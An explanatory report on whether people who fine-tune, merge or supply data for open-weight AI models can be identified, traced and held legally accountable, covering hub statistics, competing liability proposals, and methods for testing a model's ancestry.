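# Whether individual accountability can reach the people who fine-tune, merge and supply data for open-weight AI models

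## Who contributes to open-weight models and what it would take to hold one of them accountable

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own hardware and change it. Many of the people who make changes do so independently of any company. They retrain a published model on data they choose, blend several models into one, or compile the data that others train on. They post the results on public websites, often under a username.

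Regulators and researchers have mostly concentrated on the companies that train the original models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, see a possible gap in the rules because a person who modifies a model can undo the company's safety measures. It is much less clear whether a court, a regulator, a professional body or the website hosting the model could hold that person accountable if the modified model harmed someone.

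### Weights, fine-tunes and merges

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the examples in the training data, and the weights then determine how the model responds to anything a user types. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model and cut some of them off. A developer that publishes the weights loses both abilities, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. The organisation that trained and released the model is the upstream developer, and the published model that others modify is the base model.

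An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because open source also requires a data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Someone who builds on one of these models therefore cannot look up what data it was trained on.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) includes an interview with a hobbyist who had asked Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image model, for a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress. He got either a kimono or something unrelated, so he collected pictures of hanbok, labelled each one by hand and fine-tuned the model on them.

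The same procedure can remove a model's refusals. If an upstream developer has trained a language model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a fine-tuner can train it to stop refusing. Some people instead edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. Either method produces a safeguards-removed model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests. Uploaders tend to advertise these models as "uncensored".

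Fine-tuners often publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user loads on top of the base model, instead of a whole model. Suppose one layer of the base model is a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 16.8 million in all. In the most common method, the fine-tuner leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 16) and *A* (16 by 4,096), and the adapted model computes with *W* + *BA*. The two tables hold 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent as many as *W*, so an adapter is cheap to train and quick to share. An adapter does nothing without a base model, so any harm comes from the combination of the two.

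A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without new training. The simplest method is to average the weights, which takes little computing power and no data. The term "derivative model" covers merges, fine-tuned models and quantized copies, whose weights have been rounded so that the model fits on a smaller machine.

People exchange the files on model hubs, websites that host models and datasets their users upload. Hugging Face is the largest and hosts every type of model. Civitai specialises in image generation, and its users can combine two models on the site without using their own hardware.

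### How many there are

Hugging Face passed two million public models in 2025. AI World, a site that tracks the field, calculated that the first million took over 1,000 days and the second only 335. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. Hugging Face also hosts about a million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*.

Nobody can say exactly how many of the three million derive from something else, but counts for single families give an idea. The largest family is Qwen, the open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba. The analyst firm Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives every day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account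 of Hugging Face's autumn report. These numbers depend heavily on the counting method. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) gave a little over 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model whose uploader had tagged it with the Qwen name.

Downloads are a better guide to how much individuals matter. In the same spring report, Hugging Face attributed 17 per cent of downloads before 2022 to independent or unaffiliated developers, and 39 per cent in 2025. Models from individuals, or from scattered groups with no clear home country, made up about half of all downloads over four years, which complicates any remedy that starts with choosing a country's courts. But about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. Accountability is therefore a practical matter for only a small number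 of contributors.

Some of this small group publish models with the safeguards removed. Of the thirty models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and one of these, a version of an Alibaba image model, was listed with 2.18 million downloads. Uploaders choose these labels themselves, and the labels don't prove anything about what a model will do. Usernames also don't show whether one person or a small company runs an account.

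About one in seven of the repositories (project folders) that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from software that identifies itself as an AI agent, 凤凰网 reported. Someone presumably holds each account, but that person may not have looked at the upload before it was published.

### What a contributor does and what a contributor can know

From here on, "contributor" means a person who publishes a fine-tune, a merge or a dataset as an individual rather than on behalf of a company. Blame in most legal systems depends largely on what someone foresaw or should have foreseen, so what a contributor could have known about later use matters a great deal.

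Fine-tuners know their own data and purpose, but they know far less about the base model, and less still about what happens after release. Kang and colleagues interviewed nineteen people in the United States who independently build and publish image models. Seventeen had other full-time occupations, among them a hair designer and a physiotherapist. The interviewees described their models as "out of control" once released, because they couldn't see what users or other model makers did with them unless someone got in touch. Seven of the nineteen resisted strict platform rules, mainly because they could not confidently vouch for the safety of a model that was built on someone else's base model and would be used by strangers.

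This is decent evidence about what a well-meaning hobbyist can foresee, but weak evidence about people who strip safeguards on purpose. The participants had volunteered for a university study about responsible practice, and the researchers noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give answers that made them look good. One interviewee, however, said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences want offensive pictures. People can also foresee much more than the hobbyists' accounts suggest. Kang and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber fine-tuned on posts from a single internet forum and uploaded for anyone to use. Its maker could not have known who would download it, but could hardly have been surprised by the kind of text it produced.

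Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier can raise a model's risk without intending to, for instance when a legitimate improvement in ability also helps someone do damage. Modifiers may not know enough about the base model to notice this, and the upstream developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

Merge authors are a step further from the training data. They choose which models to combine and in what proportions, and may never see any of the data behind them. They can, however, test the models. One person Kang and colleagues spoke to had come across harmful models while remixing other people's work, and began testing models before she used them. Another ran a set of prompts through several candidates and picked the safer ones. Such testing is sensible, but it only catches problems the tester thinks to look for.

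Dataset contributors know better than anyone what is in their files but are the worst placed to know how others will use them. A collection of abusive messages can be used to train a filter that blocks abuse or a model that writes it. Policy proposals also tend to overlook these contributors. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as any actor who modifies another actor's foundation model (a general model that others adapt), which includes fine-tuners and merge authors but excludes people who only publish data. In practice, the same person often supplies data and fine-tunes models. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuners commonly scraped artists' work from the web without confirming the licence, and some chose copies without watermarks. If they then publish the collection, everyone who trains on it inherits its problems.

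### Who could impose a penalty

Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties, because a court can impose a fine or a prison sentence. Public prosecutors bring the case, but they need an offence that fits, and most offences require some guilty knowledge or intention. Few are written with model makers in mind. One exception is in the British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, which included an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years.

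In a civil case, the injured person sues, and a court can order the defendant to pay compensation or to stop doing something. Claimants usually rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between private parties. They generally have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage. Williams and colleagues list clarifying how tort law applies to people who modify models as one option for governments, which suggests that the current law is unclear. Even a successful claimant may recover little, because most hobbyists cannot pay much.

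Regulators can impose fines or order corrections when someone breaks a rule, even if no one was harmed. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data used for training or fine-tuning, with fines of up to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for manufacturers of digital products, and the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. According to the AI Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, so someone who modifies a model might in principle count as a provider. But Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to fall within scope.

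A professional body can reprimand a member, suspend them or strike them off, and for a doctor or a solicitor that may be worse than a fine. It has no power over anyone else, including the interface designers in Kang and colleagues' study, who have no licence to lose. The study also included a physiotherapist who made image models for educational materials. That person's regulator oversees the treatment of patients, and would probably struggle to show that a badly made image model fell within its remit.

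Hubs can take down a model or deactivate the account that posted it. They do this under their terms of use, without going to court, and the contributor's country makes little difference. The contributor loses an audience and perhaps some standing among other model makers. A takedown does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### The four conditions of reach

A contributor is within reach when four conditions hold together:

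- **Duty.** Some rule, in law or elsewhere, obliges this person to do or avoid something.
- **Identity.** Someone can find out who the person is.
- **Tracing.** The evidence ties the person's own contribution to the harm.
- **Enforcement.** A court, regulator or other body with power over the person can make them answer.

If any one of these conditions fails, the others are of little use. A claimant may have a named defendant, a clear breach and an expert report on causation, and still recover nothing because the defendant lives in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment.

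The four requirements do not apply equally to every mechanism, and lighter penalties tend to be easier to impose. A suit for damages must meet all four in full. A hub can close an account for a breach of its terms without learning the owner's legal name or showing that anyone was harmed. Prosecutors and regulators fall in between. They need a real person, usually one within their own territory or one whom another state will hand over, but they do not need an injured victim if the offence is making or possessing a certain kind of model.

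A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. A company in China releases a multilingual base model. A contributor in Poland, using a real name, publishes a dataset of questions and answers about common medicines, gathered from public forums, and a few of the answers give the wrong dose. A fine-tuner in Brazil, who posts under a handle, trains the base model on that dataset and uploads the result. A merge author, known only by a username, combines the Brazilian model with two others, one of which has had its safeguards removed. A German firm likes the merge's performance and builds a health assistant on it, which makes the firm the deployer, the party that puts a model to use in a product or service. A person in Ireland asks the assistant how much of a painkiller is safe to take, follows the answer and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

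The German firm has an address and paying customers, and the patient's lawyer will almost certainly begin there. Each person further back is harder to reach for a different reason. The Polish contributor is easy to find and lives under EU law, but may never have owed a duty to a stranger using somebody else's product. The Brazilian fine-tuner may be identifiable if the hub cooperates, but an Irish judgment would then have to go through the Brazilian courts. The merge author arguably made the most reckless choice of the three, but has no known address. It would also be hard to trace the wrong dose to any of them, because it could have come from the Polish dataset, the original base model, either of the two other models, or the way the German firm set up its assistant.

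## Three views of who should answer for a modified model

In the painkiller case, the German firm is easy to sue, but most of the people who built the model its product uses are not. Legislators and policy researchers disagree about whether that is a gap in the law or roughly the right result. Some would place duties on the person who changed the model. Others would place them on the companies around that person, namely the upstream developer, the hub and the deployer. A third group would leave contributors alone unless they break a law that applies to everybody.

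Hardly anyone holds one of these views in a pure form. Williams and colleagues consider each option and recommend a mixture. A bill aimed at large laboratories can also change a hobbyist's legal position, even if no legislator thought about hobbyists. But the three views rest on different beliefs about who can foresee harm, who can pay for it and who would obey a new rule.

### Duties on the contributor

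The argument for holding contributors to account runs like this:

1. The contributor chooses the change and usually knows what it is for.
2. A change can make a model more dangerous than the version its developer tested.
3. Rules for upstream developers will fail if anyone can undo their effect.
4. So a regulator needs the power to deal directly with the person who made the change.

Knowing what a model will be used for matters a great deal here. The Chinese company in the painkiller case published a general model and could not know that a stranger in Brazil would train it on questions about medicines, but the stranger knew. Williams and colleagues suggest that because modifiers know the purpose, the risks they introduce may be easier to foresee, particularly when they adapt a model to a single field.

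There is also good technical evidence that modifying a model can make it more dangerous. In studies that Williams and colleagues review, researchers undid models' safety training at low cost and kept most of the models' abilities. Others improved models' abilities, for example by teaching a model to use a search engine, or by having it produce several answers and pick the best one. One survey measured such improvements by how much extra computing power in the original training would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques it covered were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A contributor with a small budget may therefore be able to raise a model's abilities above the level at which its developer tested it.

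Modified copies are a problem for any law aimed only at upstream developers. If the law requires a model to refuse certain questions, a company can comply, and a week later someone else can post a modified copy that answers them, perhaps without breaking any law. A company could also exploit the gap on purpose. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that is barred from training on certain data and sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on that data.

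Direct duties on contributors would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the upstream developer, which can do little once the weights are public. Well-meaning contributors would also know what they had to do. Even light duties, such as registering a modified model or updating its documentation, would let the regulator see who makes these models and what they change. Heavier duties could include testing for new dangerous abilities, restoring safeguards, reporting incidents, or avoiding certain training data, such as material on biological weapons. Proposals to license AI developers, as governments license doctors, take a similar approach.

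The AI LEAD Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would put some contributors in the same legal category as the large companies. The bill would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and the introduced version on congress.wiki defines "developer" to include anyone who substantially modifies a covered product. According to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the rules would govern any lawsuit filed after enactment, whenever the harm or the conduct behind it took place. A contributor could therefore face a claim over a model posted years before the bill became law.

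The main objection is that contributors are too many, too varied and too poorly informed for a regulator to supervise. Williams and colleagues take this seriously and expect the burden to fall hardest on the smallest developers, some of whom would give up while others ignored the rules because they thought enforcement unlikely. A regulator with thousands of people to watch would have less time for each. If all of them had to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, there might not be enough qualified people to do the work well. Many contributors could also break a rule without knowing it. One study that Williams and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it.

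Their answer is to make the rule narrow. They propose asking three things about a modified model:

- **Is the original model already subject to regulation?** If it isn't, the modifier owes nothing under the scheme.
- **Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally alter the safeguards in a significant way?** If so, the duties apply, perhaps with an exemption where the upstream developer has shown that the model could not be dangerous even without safeguards.
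- **Did the modifier have some other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable?** A warning from the upstream developer would count, or a big jump in ability at high-risk tasks, or the use of a great deal of computing power. They suggest starting the computing threshold high, perhaps at a tenth of the figure that brings an upstream developer under regulation.

Anyone covered by the scheme would have to register and then show either that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that another measure had dealt with the risk.

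The hobbyist who trained an image model on pictures of hanbok would have no duties under the scheme. In the painkiller case, the scheme might well cover the merge author, who blended in a model with its safeguards removed. It probably would not cover the Brazilian fine-tuner. It would not cover the Polish contributor, who supplied a dataset rather than a model, even though the wrong dose may have come from that dataset. If the Chinese base model were too weak for the scheme to cover, none of the three would have any duties.

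This version deals fairly well with the complaint about burdening thousands of harmless hobbyists. It does much less to help enforcement, because the people it still covers have the most reason to hide. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers, and would add duties on modifiers only if modified models went on causing enough harm.

### Duties on the firms around the contributor

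Some argue that companies should answer for a modified model because upstream developers, hubs and deployers are few compared with contributors, they usually have money or insurance, and a court can find them. Supporters also make an economic argument, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in 1970, that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, a hobbyist is often the wrong person to bear the cost, even when the hobbyist made the mistake.

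Liability gives people less reason to prevent harm when they could not pay for it. Lawyers call such defendants judgment-proof. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, and $5,000 of expert testing would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The testing is worth doing because it reduces expected losses by $10,000, twice what it costs. A company that would have to pay the full million has a reason to do it. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings can lose at most $20,000, so the testing reduces that person's expected loss by only $200. A hobbyist who thinks only about money will skip the testing, and victims could recover at most $20,000 of a $1 million loss.

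A firm that gives people access to a model is better placed because it can see how customers use the product, add filters, cut off abusers, buy insurance and spread the cost over its prices. Some writers see that as a reason to drop the question of carelessness altogether. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that creators of frontier models, the most capable of their time, should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause, which means claimants would not have to prove carelessness. This matters for AI because claimants know much less than developers about how a model works and, as Williams and colleagues note, may struggle to prove that anyone failed to take reasonable care.

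Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues from fairness more than economics. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), written during an American dispute over Chinese open-weight models, assigns responsibility to whoever controlled the choice that made the harm possible. Model creators would answer for testing and the decision to release, hubs for accurate information about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, product builders for what a system may do, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety: carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, bars need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. In the painkiller case, the German firm decided to let a model of uncertain origin answer questions about doses, and it could have blocked such questions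 or put a pharmacist between the model and its users.

Several American drafts from late 2026 follow the same general approach. Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself", and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. The sponsors were plainly thinking of laboratories. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a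 model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Some critics read the SAFE AI draft as making laboratories liable for versions that other people fine-tune later. That would be the most important part of the draft for the publisher of an open-weight model, which can test its own release but can't control how others later change copies of it.

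Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents (systems that use a model to take actions, such as running code or sending messages). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same aim, with damages as the remedy. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is wider in one respect. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under criminal as well as civil law. An operator could be an individual.

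One problem with making upstream developers pay is that a company gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights. Williams and colleagues list steps that upstream developers might have to take over modifications, such as monitoring fine-tuning, vetting customers and revoking access, but concede that many would be impractical for open models. If a company must pay for every change that strangers make, its safest course is to stop publishing weights, and then the hanbok hobbyist loses the model too. Buytaert's own principle that responsibility follows control also weakens the case, because it implies that some responsibility ought to fall on the fine-tuner, who alone decided what to train the model to do.

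Supporters of company liability reply that releasing weights is a choice, and that the law can limit the liability that follows. The most ambitious proposal is a model state law from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a derivative model. All the frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and they would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. The institute's *strict liability model bill full* (2026) classes the development and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have long applied to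 blasting with explosives. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

The Future of Life Institute has also published a milder alternative, *product liability model bill full* (2026), which would treat frontier developers as manufacturers "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". An open-weight developer could be held responsible for a stranger's fine-tune under one bill but not the other, which suggests that even people who favour company liability have not settled how to treat modifications.

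California had already tried to draw this line in SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the original developer would have been liable for a modified model only if the original had "materially enabled" the person who did the harm. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the developer would not have been responsible. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 950 years for that. No hobbyist would have reached that threshold, so the original developer would have kept whatever responsibility the bill attached to derivatives.

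These limits make liability more predictable for upstream developers, but many of them are also foreign. Alibaba, for example, may be no easier to sue from Ohio than a hobbyist who lives there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would address this by requiring foreign developers to name a US agent to receive legal papers before making an AI system available in the country. The Attorney General could seek a court order against any that did not. That might persuade a company with American customers to cooperate, but it would not retrieve weights that Americans had already downloaded.

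Deployers raise this problem less, because a firm that sells a product usually keeps control of it. Supporters still disagree about which firms should be held accountable. Buytaert would place obligations on hubs and product builders, while the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill exempts distributors and deployers and focuses on developers.

### No special duties, only ordinary law

People who would leave contributors alone argue that plenty of law applies already. Someone who uses a modified model to defraud people or break into computers commits a crime whether or not a statute mentions AI. In September 2026 the chief executive of Hugging Face argued that existing cyber law is probably enough. Tort law goes further than criminal law, since in principle it requires everybody to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Williams and colleagues point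 out that tort law can also deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet, because legislators don't have to specify them in advance. It applies only once harm has happened, so nobody has to spend money guarding against a danger that turns out to be imaginary.

Volunteers are central to this position. A duty that takes ten hours to satisfy fills part of one employee's week at a company, but it may take a month of spare time from a physiotherapist who makes image models in the evenings and earns nothing from them. Even a small chance of a lawsuit can deter a volunteer more than a company, because the company expects a profit in return for the risk, while the volunteer can avoid it completely by not uploading. So even a modest duty might put an end to a lot of useful work.

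If modifiers stopped their work, there would be real losses, because they adapt models to specialised needs and sometimes find and fix safety problems. Williams and colleagues expect that upstream developers will rarely adapt models this way themselves, because they lack the staff and the knowledge of each field. Some Americans who oppose new duties also argue that publishing weights is a form of speech.

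Meanwhile, the people a regulator most wants to stop would carry on. Upstream developers' terms of use typically already forbid disabling the safeguards, yet models advertised as "uncensored" are among the most popular on Hugging Face. Someone who intends to produce illegal images has already accepted the risk of prison and is unlikely to be put off by a registration form. A new duty would therefore make honest people register or quit without stopping the dishonest ones.

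Supporters can also point to how little harm anyone has traced to modified models. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm were "surprisingly scarce". A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting models with widely available weights at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act. The report gives this position only indirect support, because it was about whether to limit the publication of weights, not the liability of people who modify them. It is also more than two years old, and open models have become far more capable since.

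Open-source software offers a precedent. Anyone can copy Drupal, and Buytaert observes that a site owner could use it to run a fraudulent website. The owner is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the owner used its code. The project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles a report of a security flaw. A contributor who publishes a general-purpose fine-tune could make much the same argument. The argument is weaker for someone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed, because removing refusals has fewer ordinary uses than a web publishing system.

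The claim that volunteers would quit is mostly a prediction. Some of the hobbyists whom Kang and colleagues interviewed resisted strict platform rules, which fits the prediction. But people can dislike a rule without giving up a hobby because of it, and the study is too small to show how many would quit. Williams and colleagues also expect some small developers to leave if compliance costs a lot, though they are thinking partly of start-ups, which have investors and revenue. The effect would surely depend on the duty, since a requirement to fill in a model's documentation would put off far fewer people than a requirement to pay for outside testing.

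The more serious objection is that ordinary law acts too late and requires proof that victims can seldom get. The patient in Ireland would have to prove that a particular contributor was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. Courts also develop tort law slowly, and if a modified model helped someone cause a mass-casualty disaster, suing a hobbyist afterwards would be pointless. The scarcity of proven cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Williams and colleagues think that examples may be scarce because a causal link to a modification is so hard to prove, and because journalists report on misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model.

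Defenders reply that legislators can make specific conduct a crime without regulating contributors in general, as the British government proposed for models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Governments can also publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues suggest advising modifiers to build only on models whose developers have published responsible-use policies and technical documentation, to avoid changes that are likely to raise the risk, and to assess a model before release if they suspect they have made it more dangerous. A volunteer could follow most of this advice with little effort, and a court might later use it to decide what reasonable care required. If responsibility is hard to prove, a legislature could presume that the defendant was responsible unless the defendant showed otherwise. Williams and colleagues mention that possibility, but volunteers would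 be unlikely to welcome having to prove that they were not responsible.

To prevent catastrophes, defenders focus on the original release. Buytaert would let a government block the publication of weights only if it had clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause than it is with what people can already get, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would. Blocking a dangerous base model leaves contributors nothing to modify, but if the government mistakenly allows its release, only ordinary law remains to deal with the harm.

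### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people could, at least in principle, establish:

- **How much harm comes from modifications?** Duties on contributors make sense only if changed models do damage that the originals would not have done. If a wrongdoer could have got the same result from the base model, the contributor added little. Few investigators record which model was involved, let alone who changed it.
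- **Can anyone identify the contributor and trace the harm?** Without a reliable way to do both, direct duties would bind only the people who volunteer their names. Company liability needs less tracing, because a claimant can often stop at the deployer.
- **How would people respond to a new duty?** Those who prefer ordinary law believe that many volunteers would quit and few wrongdoers would comply. Those who want direct duties think that a narrow rule would spare nearly all the volunteers, and that some of the people who now strip safeguards openly would stop if it were clearly unlawful.
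- **How much can a company still prevent after release?** If developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, it would be reasonable to hold them responsible when the safeguards fail. While strangers can strip the safeguards cheaply, upstream liability works mainly as a charge on publishing weights at all.

The legal questions are harder to settle with evidence. One is whether a person who gives a model away owes any duty of care to strangers who use somebody else's product built on it. The case for company liability doesn't depend on the answer, but the other two positions do. If courts found a broad duty, ordinary law would reach many contributors and a special regime would add less. If they found none, "ordinary law" would in practice mean criminal law plus a few specific statutes.

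Another question is when a change is large enough to move responsibility from the upstream developer to the modifier. The AI LEAD Act and the product liability model bill both rely on substantial change, while SB 1047 relied partly on computing power. Abliteration takes almost no computing power, so under SB 1047's threshold an abliterated model would have remained a derivative of the original. But abliteration changes a model's behaviour more than most modifications do, so under a test based on behaviour, responsibility would pass to whoever made the edit.

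The last question is whether a judgment or order against a contributor in another country would have any effect. Supporters of direct duties need it to, at least for the few people whose models are both popular and dangerous. Supporters of company liability face the same question about Alibaba and rely on its wish to keep doing business abroad.

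## Whether a contributor can be identified and a harm traced to one contribution

Two of the four conditions of reach are that an investigator can find the person behind an upload and that an expert can connect that person's file to the harm. In the painkiller case, the Polish contributor is the easiest person to name but probably the hardest to tie to the wrong dose. An expert might well work out what the merge author did without learning who the merge author is.

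### From a username to a person

Opening a Hugging Face account takes little more than an email address and a username. The account's public page shows what it has uploaded, the date of each change to the files, and whatever the owner chooses to add, such as an employer or a link to another profile. Many contributors add a lot because they want recognition. Kang and colleagues found that hobbyists used attribution labels, which hubs promote for transparency, partly to build a reputation. Two of the nineteen hobbyists also took paid commissions, which usually leave payment records. People often reuse a username on several sites, so a claimant's lawyer may find the real name behind a model page without a court's help.

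The hub also holds information that the public can't see, normally including the owner's email address, the IP addresses they logged in from and, for paying customers, billing details. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to subpoena the hub. Judges usually want some proof that the claim is genuine first, because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. English and Irish courts can make a similar order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order, against a business that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently. An American hub might ignore an Irish order, but the patient's lawyers could then go to a US federal court, which can gather evidence for foreign cases.

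These orders seldom produce a name. The lawyers usually get an email address and some IP addresses, then need a second order against the email company or internet provider. Providers may keep the relevant records for only weeks or months, so a patient who learns a year later which model gave the advice will probably be too late. Some mobile networks share one IP address among hundreds of customers. Even a good record identifies only the person who pays for the connection, who could be the uploader's parent or landlord.

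Someone who wants to hide can easily defeat all of this with a throwaway email address and a VPN, a service that passes a user's traffic through its own servers. Police can go further by searching devices or asking foreign police for help, but they are unlikely to do so over a careless merge. Hubs could identify more contributors by checking identities before accepting uploads.

Contributors are harder to trace when they share models outside the hubs. Twelve of the nineteen hobbyists shared models through private groups on Discord, a chat service, and six of those shared them nowhere else. Discord has account records too, but a claimant must first know that the group exists. A file-sharing network such as BitTorrent has no central company to ask. Its users download pieces of a file from one another and can see each other's IP addresses, but this only shows who is sharing the model now. Anyone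 can still compute a file's hash, a short code that depends on its exact contents, and check whether the same file was once on a hub under somebody's account, but changing a single weight breaks the match.

An investigator may also identify the wrong person. People routinely re-upload other people's models, often as quantized copies, so the account that supplied a file may belong to someone who made no important changes. To find out who made them, the investigator needs to know the model's ancestry.

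### What hubs record about ancestry

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model in a description file, but it doesn't require this or verify what they write. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), some uploaders record the parent in the description and others only in a technical configuration file.

In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent model in only 25.8 per cent. They estimate that 99.6 per cent of the site's models are fine-tuned, so hardly any of the repositories without this information hold base models, which have no parent to declare. Popular models, which matter most for accountability, have better records, but 54.3 per cent of the top fifth by downloads still lacked the information.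 Lan and colleagues add that users often copy descriptions from other repositories or alter them in ways that misstate the parent.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the relationships that uploaders had declared among 1.86 million models. Some lines of descent were nearly forty generations long. On average, a parent model's description was about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivative models had descriptions whose wording suggested that software had written them.

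The licence also changed between parent and child in 14.98 per cent (about 48,000) of 320,065 declared links, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms as well, including a ban on sexually explicit uses. When that licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such ban. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that restrictive terms also disappeared in 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application.

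Licence drift makes it harder to show what a contributor knew. If the Chinese company in the painkiller case had forbidden medical use, the merge author might have seen only a permissive licence on the Brazilian model and never known about the restriction. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders declared, and uploaders who don't name a parent model may well be careless about its licence too.

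### Testing whether one model derives from another

When the record is missing, an expert can compare the models themselves. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that works even if the expert can only send questions to a model and read its answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model fairly little, so the new model tends to go on answering like its parent. The test has four steps:

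1. The expert collects a few thousand random sentence openings with no obvious next word.
2. The suspect model and the possible parent each continue every opening, and the expert calculates how often their first token (a word or part of a word) is the same.
3. The expert repeats the comparison between the suspect and several control models, which are similar in kind but unrelated to it.
4. The expert concludes that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if those two agree more often than the suspect agrees with any control, by a wider margin than chance would explain.

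The agreement rate, μ, is the number of openings on which the two models agree divided by the total number of openings, *T*. Suppose *T* is 3,000, and the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,650 openings (55 per cent) and with the closest control on 1,200 (40 per cent). The gap is more than eleven times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The expert must also set a stricter threshold when there are more controls, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten controls and the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the clearest comparison has to pass at 0.5 per cent.

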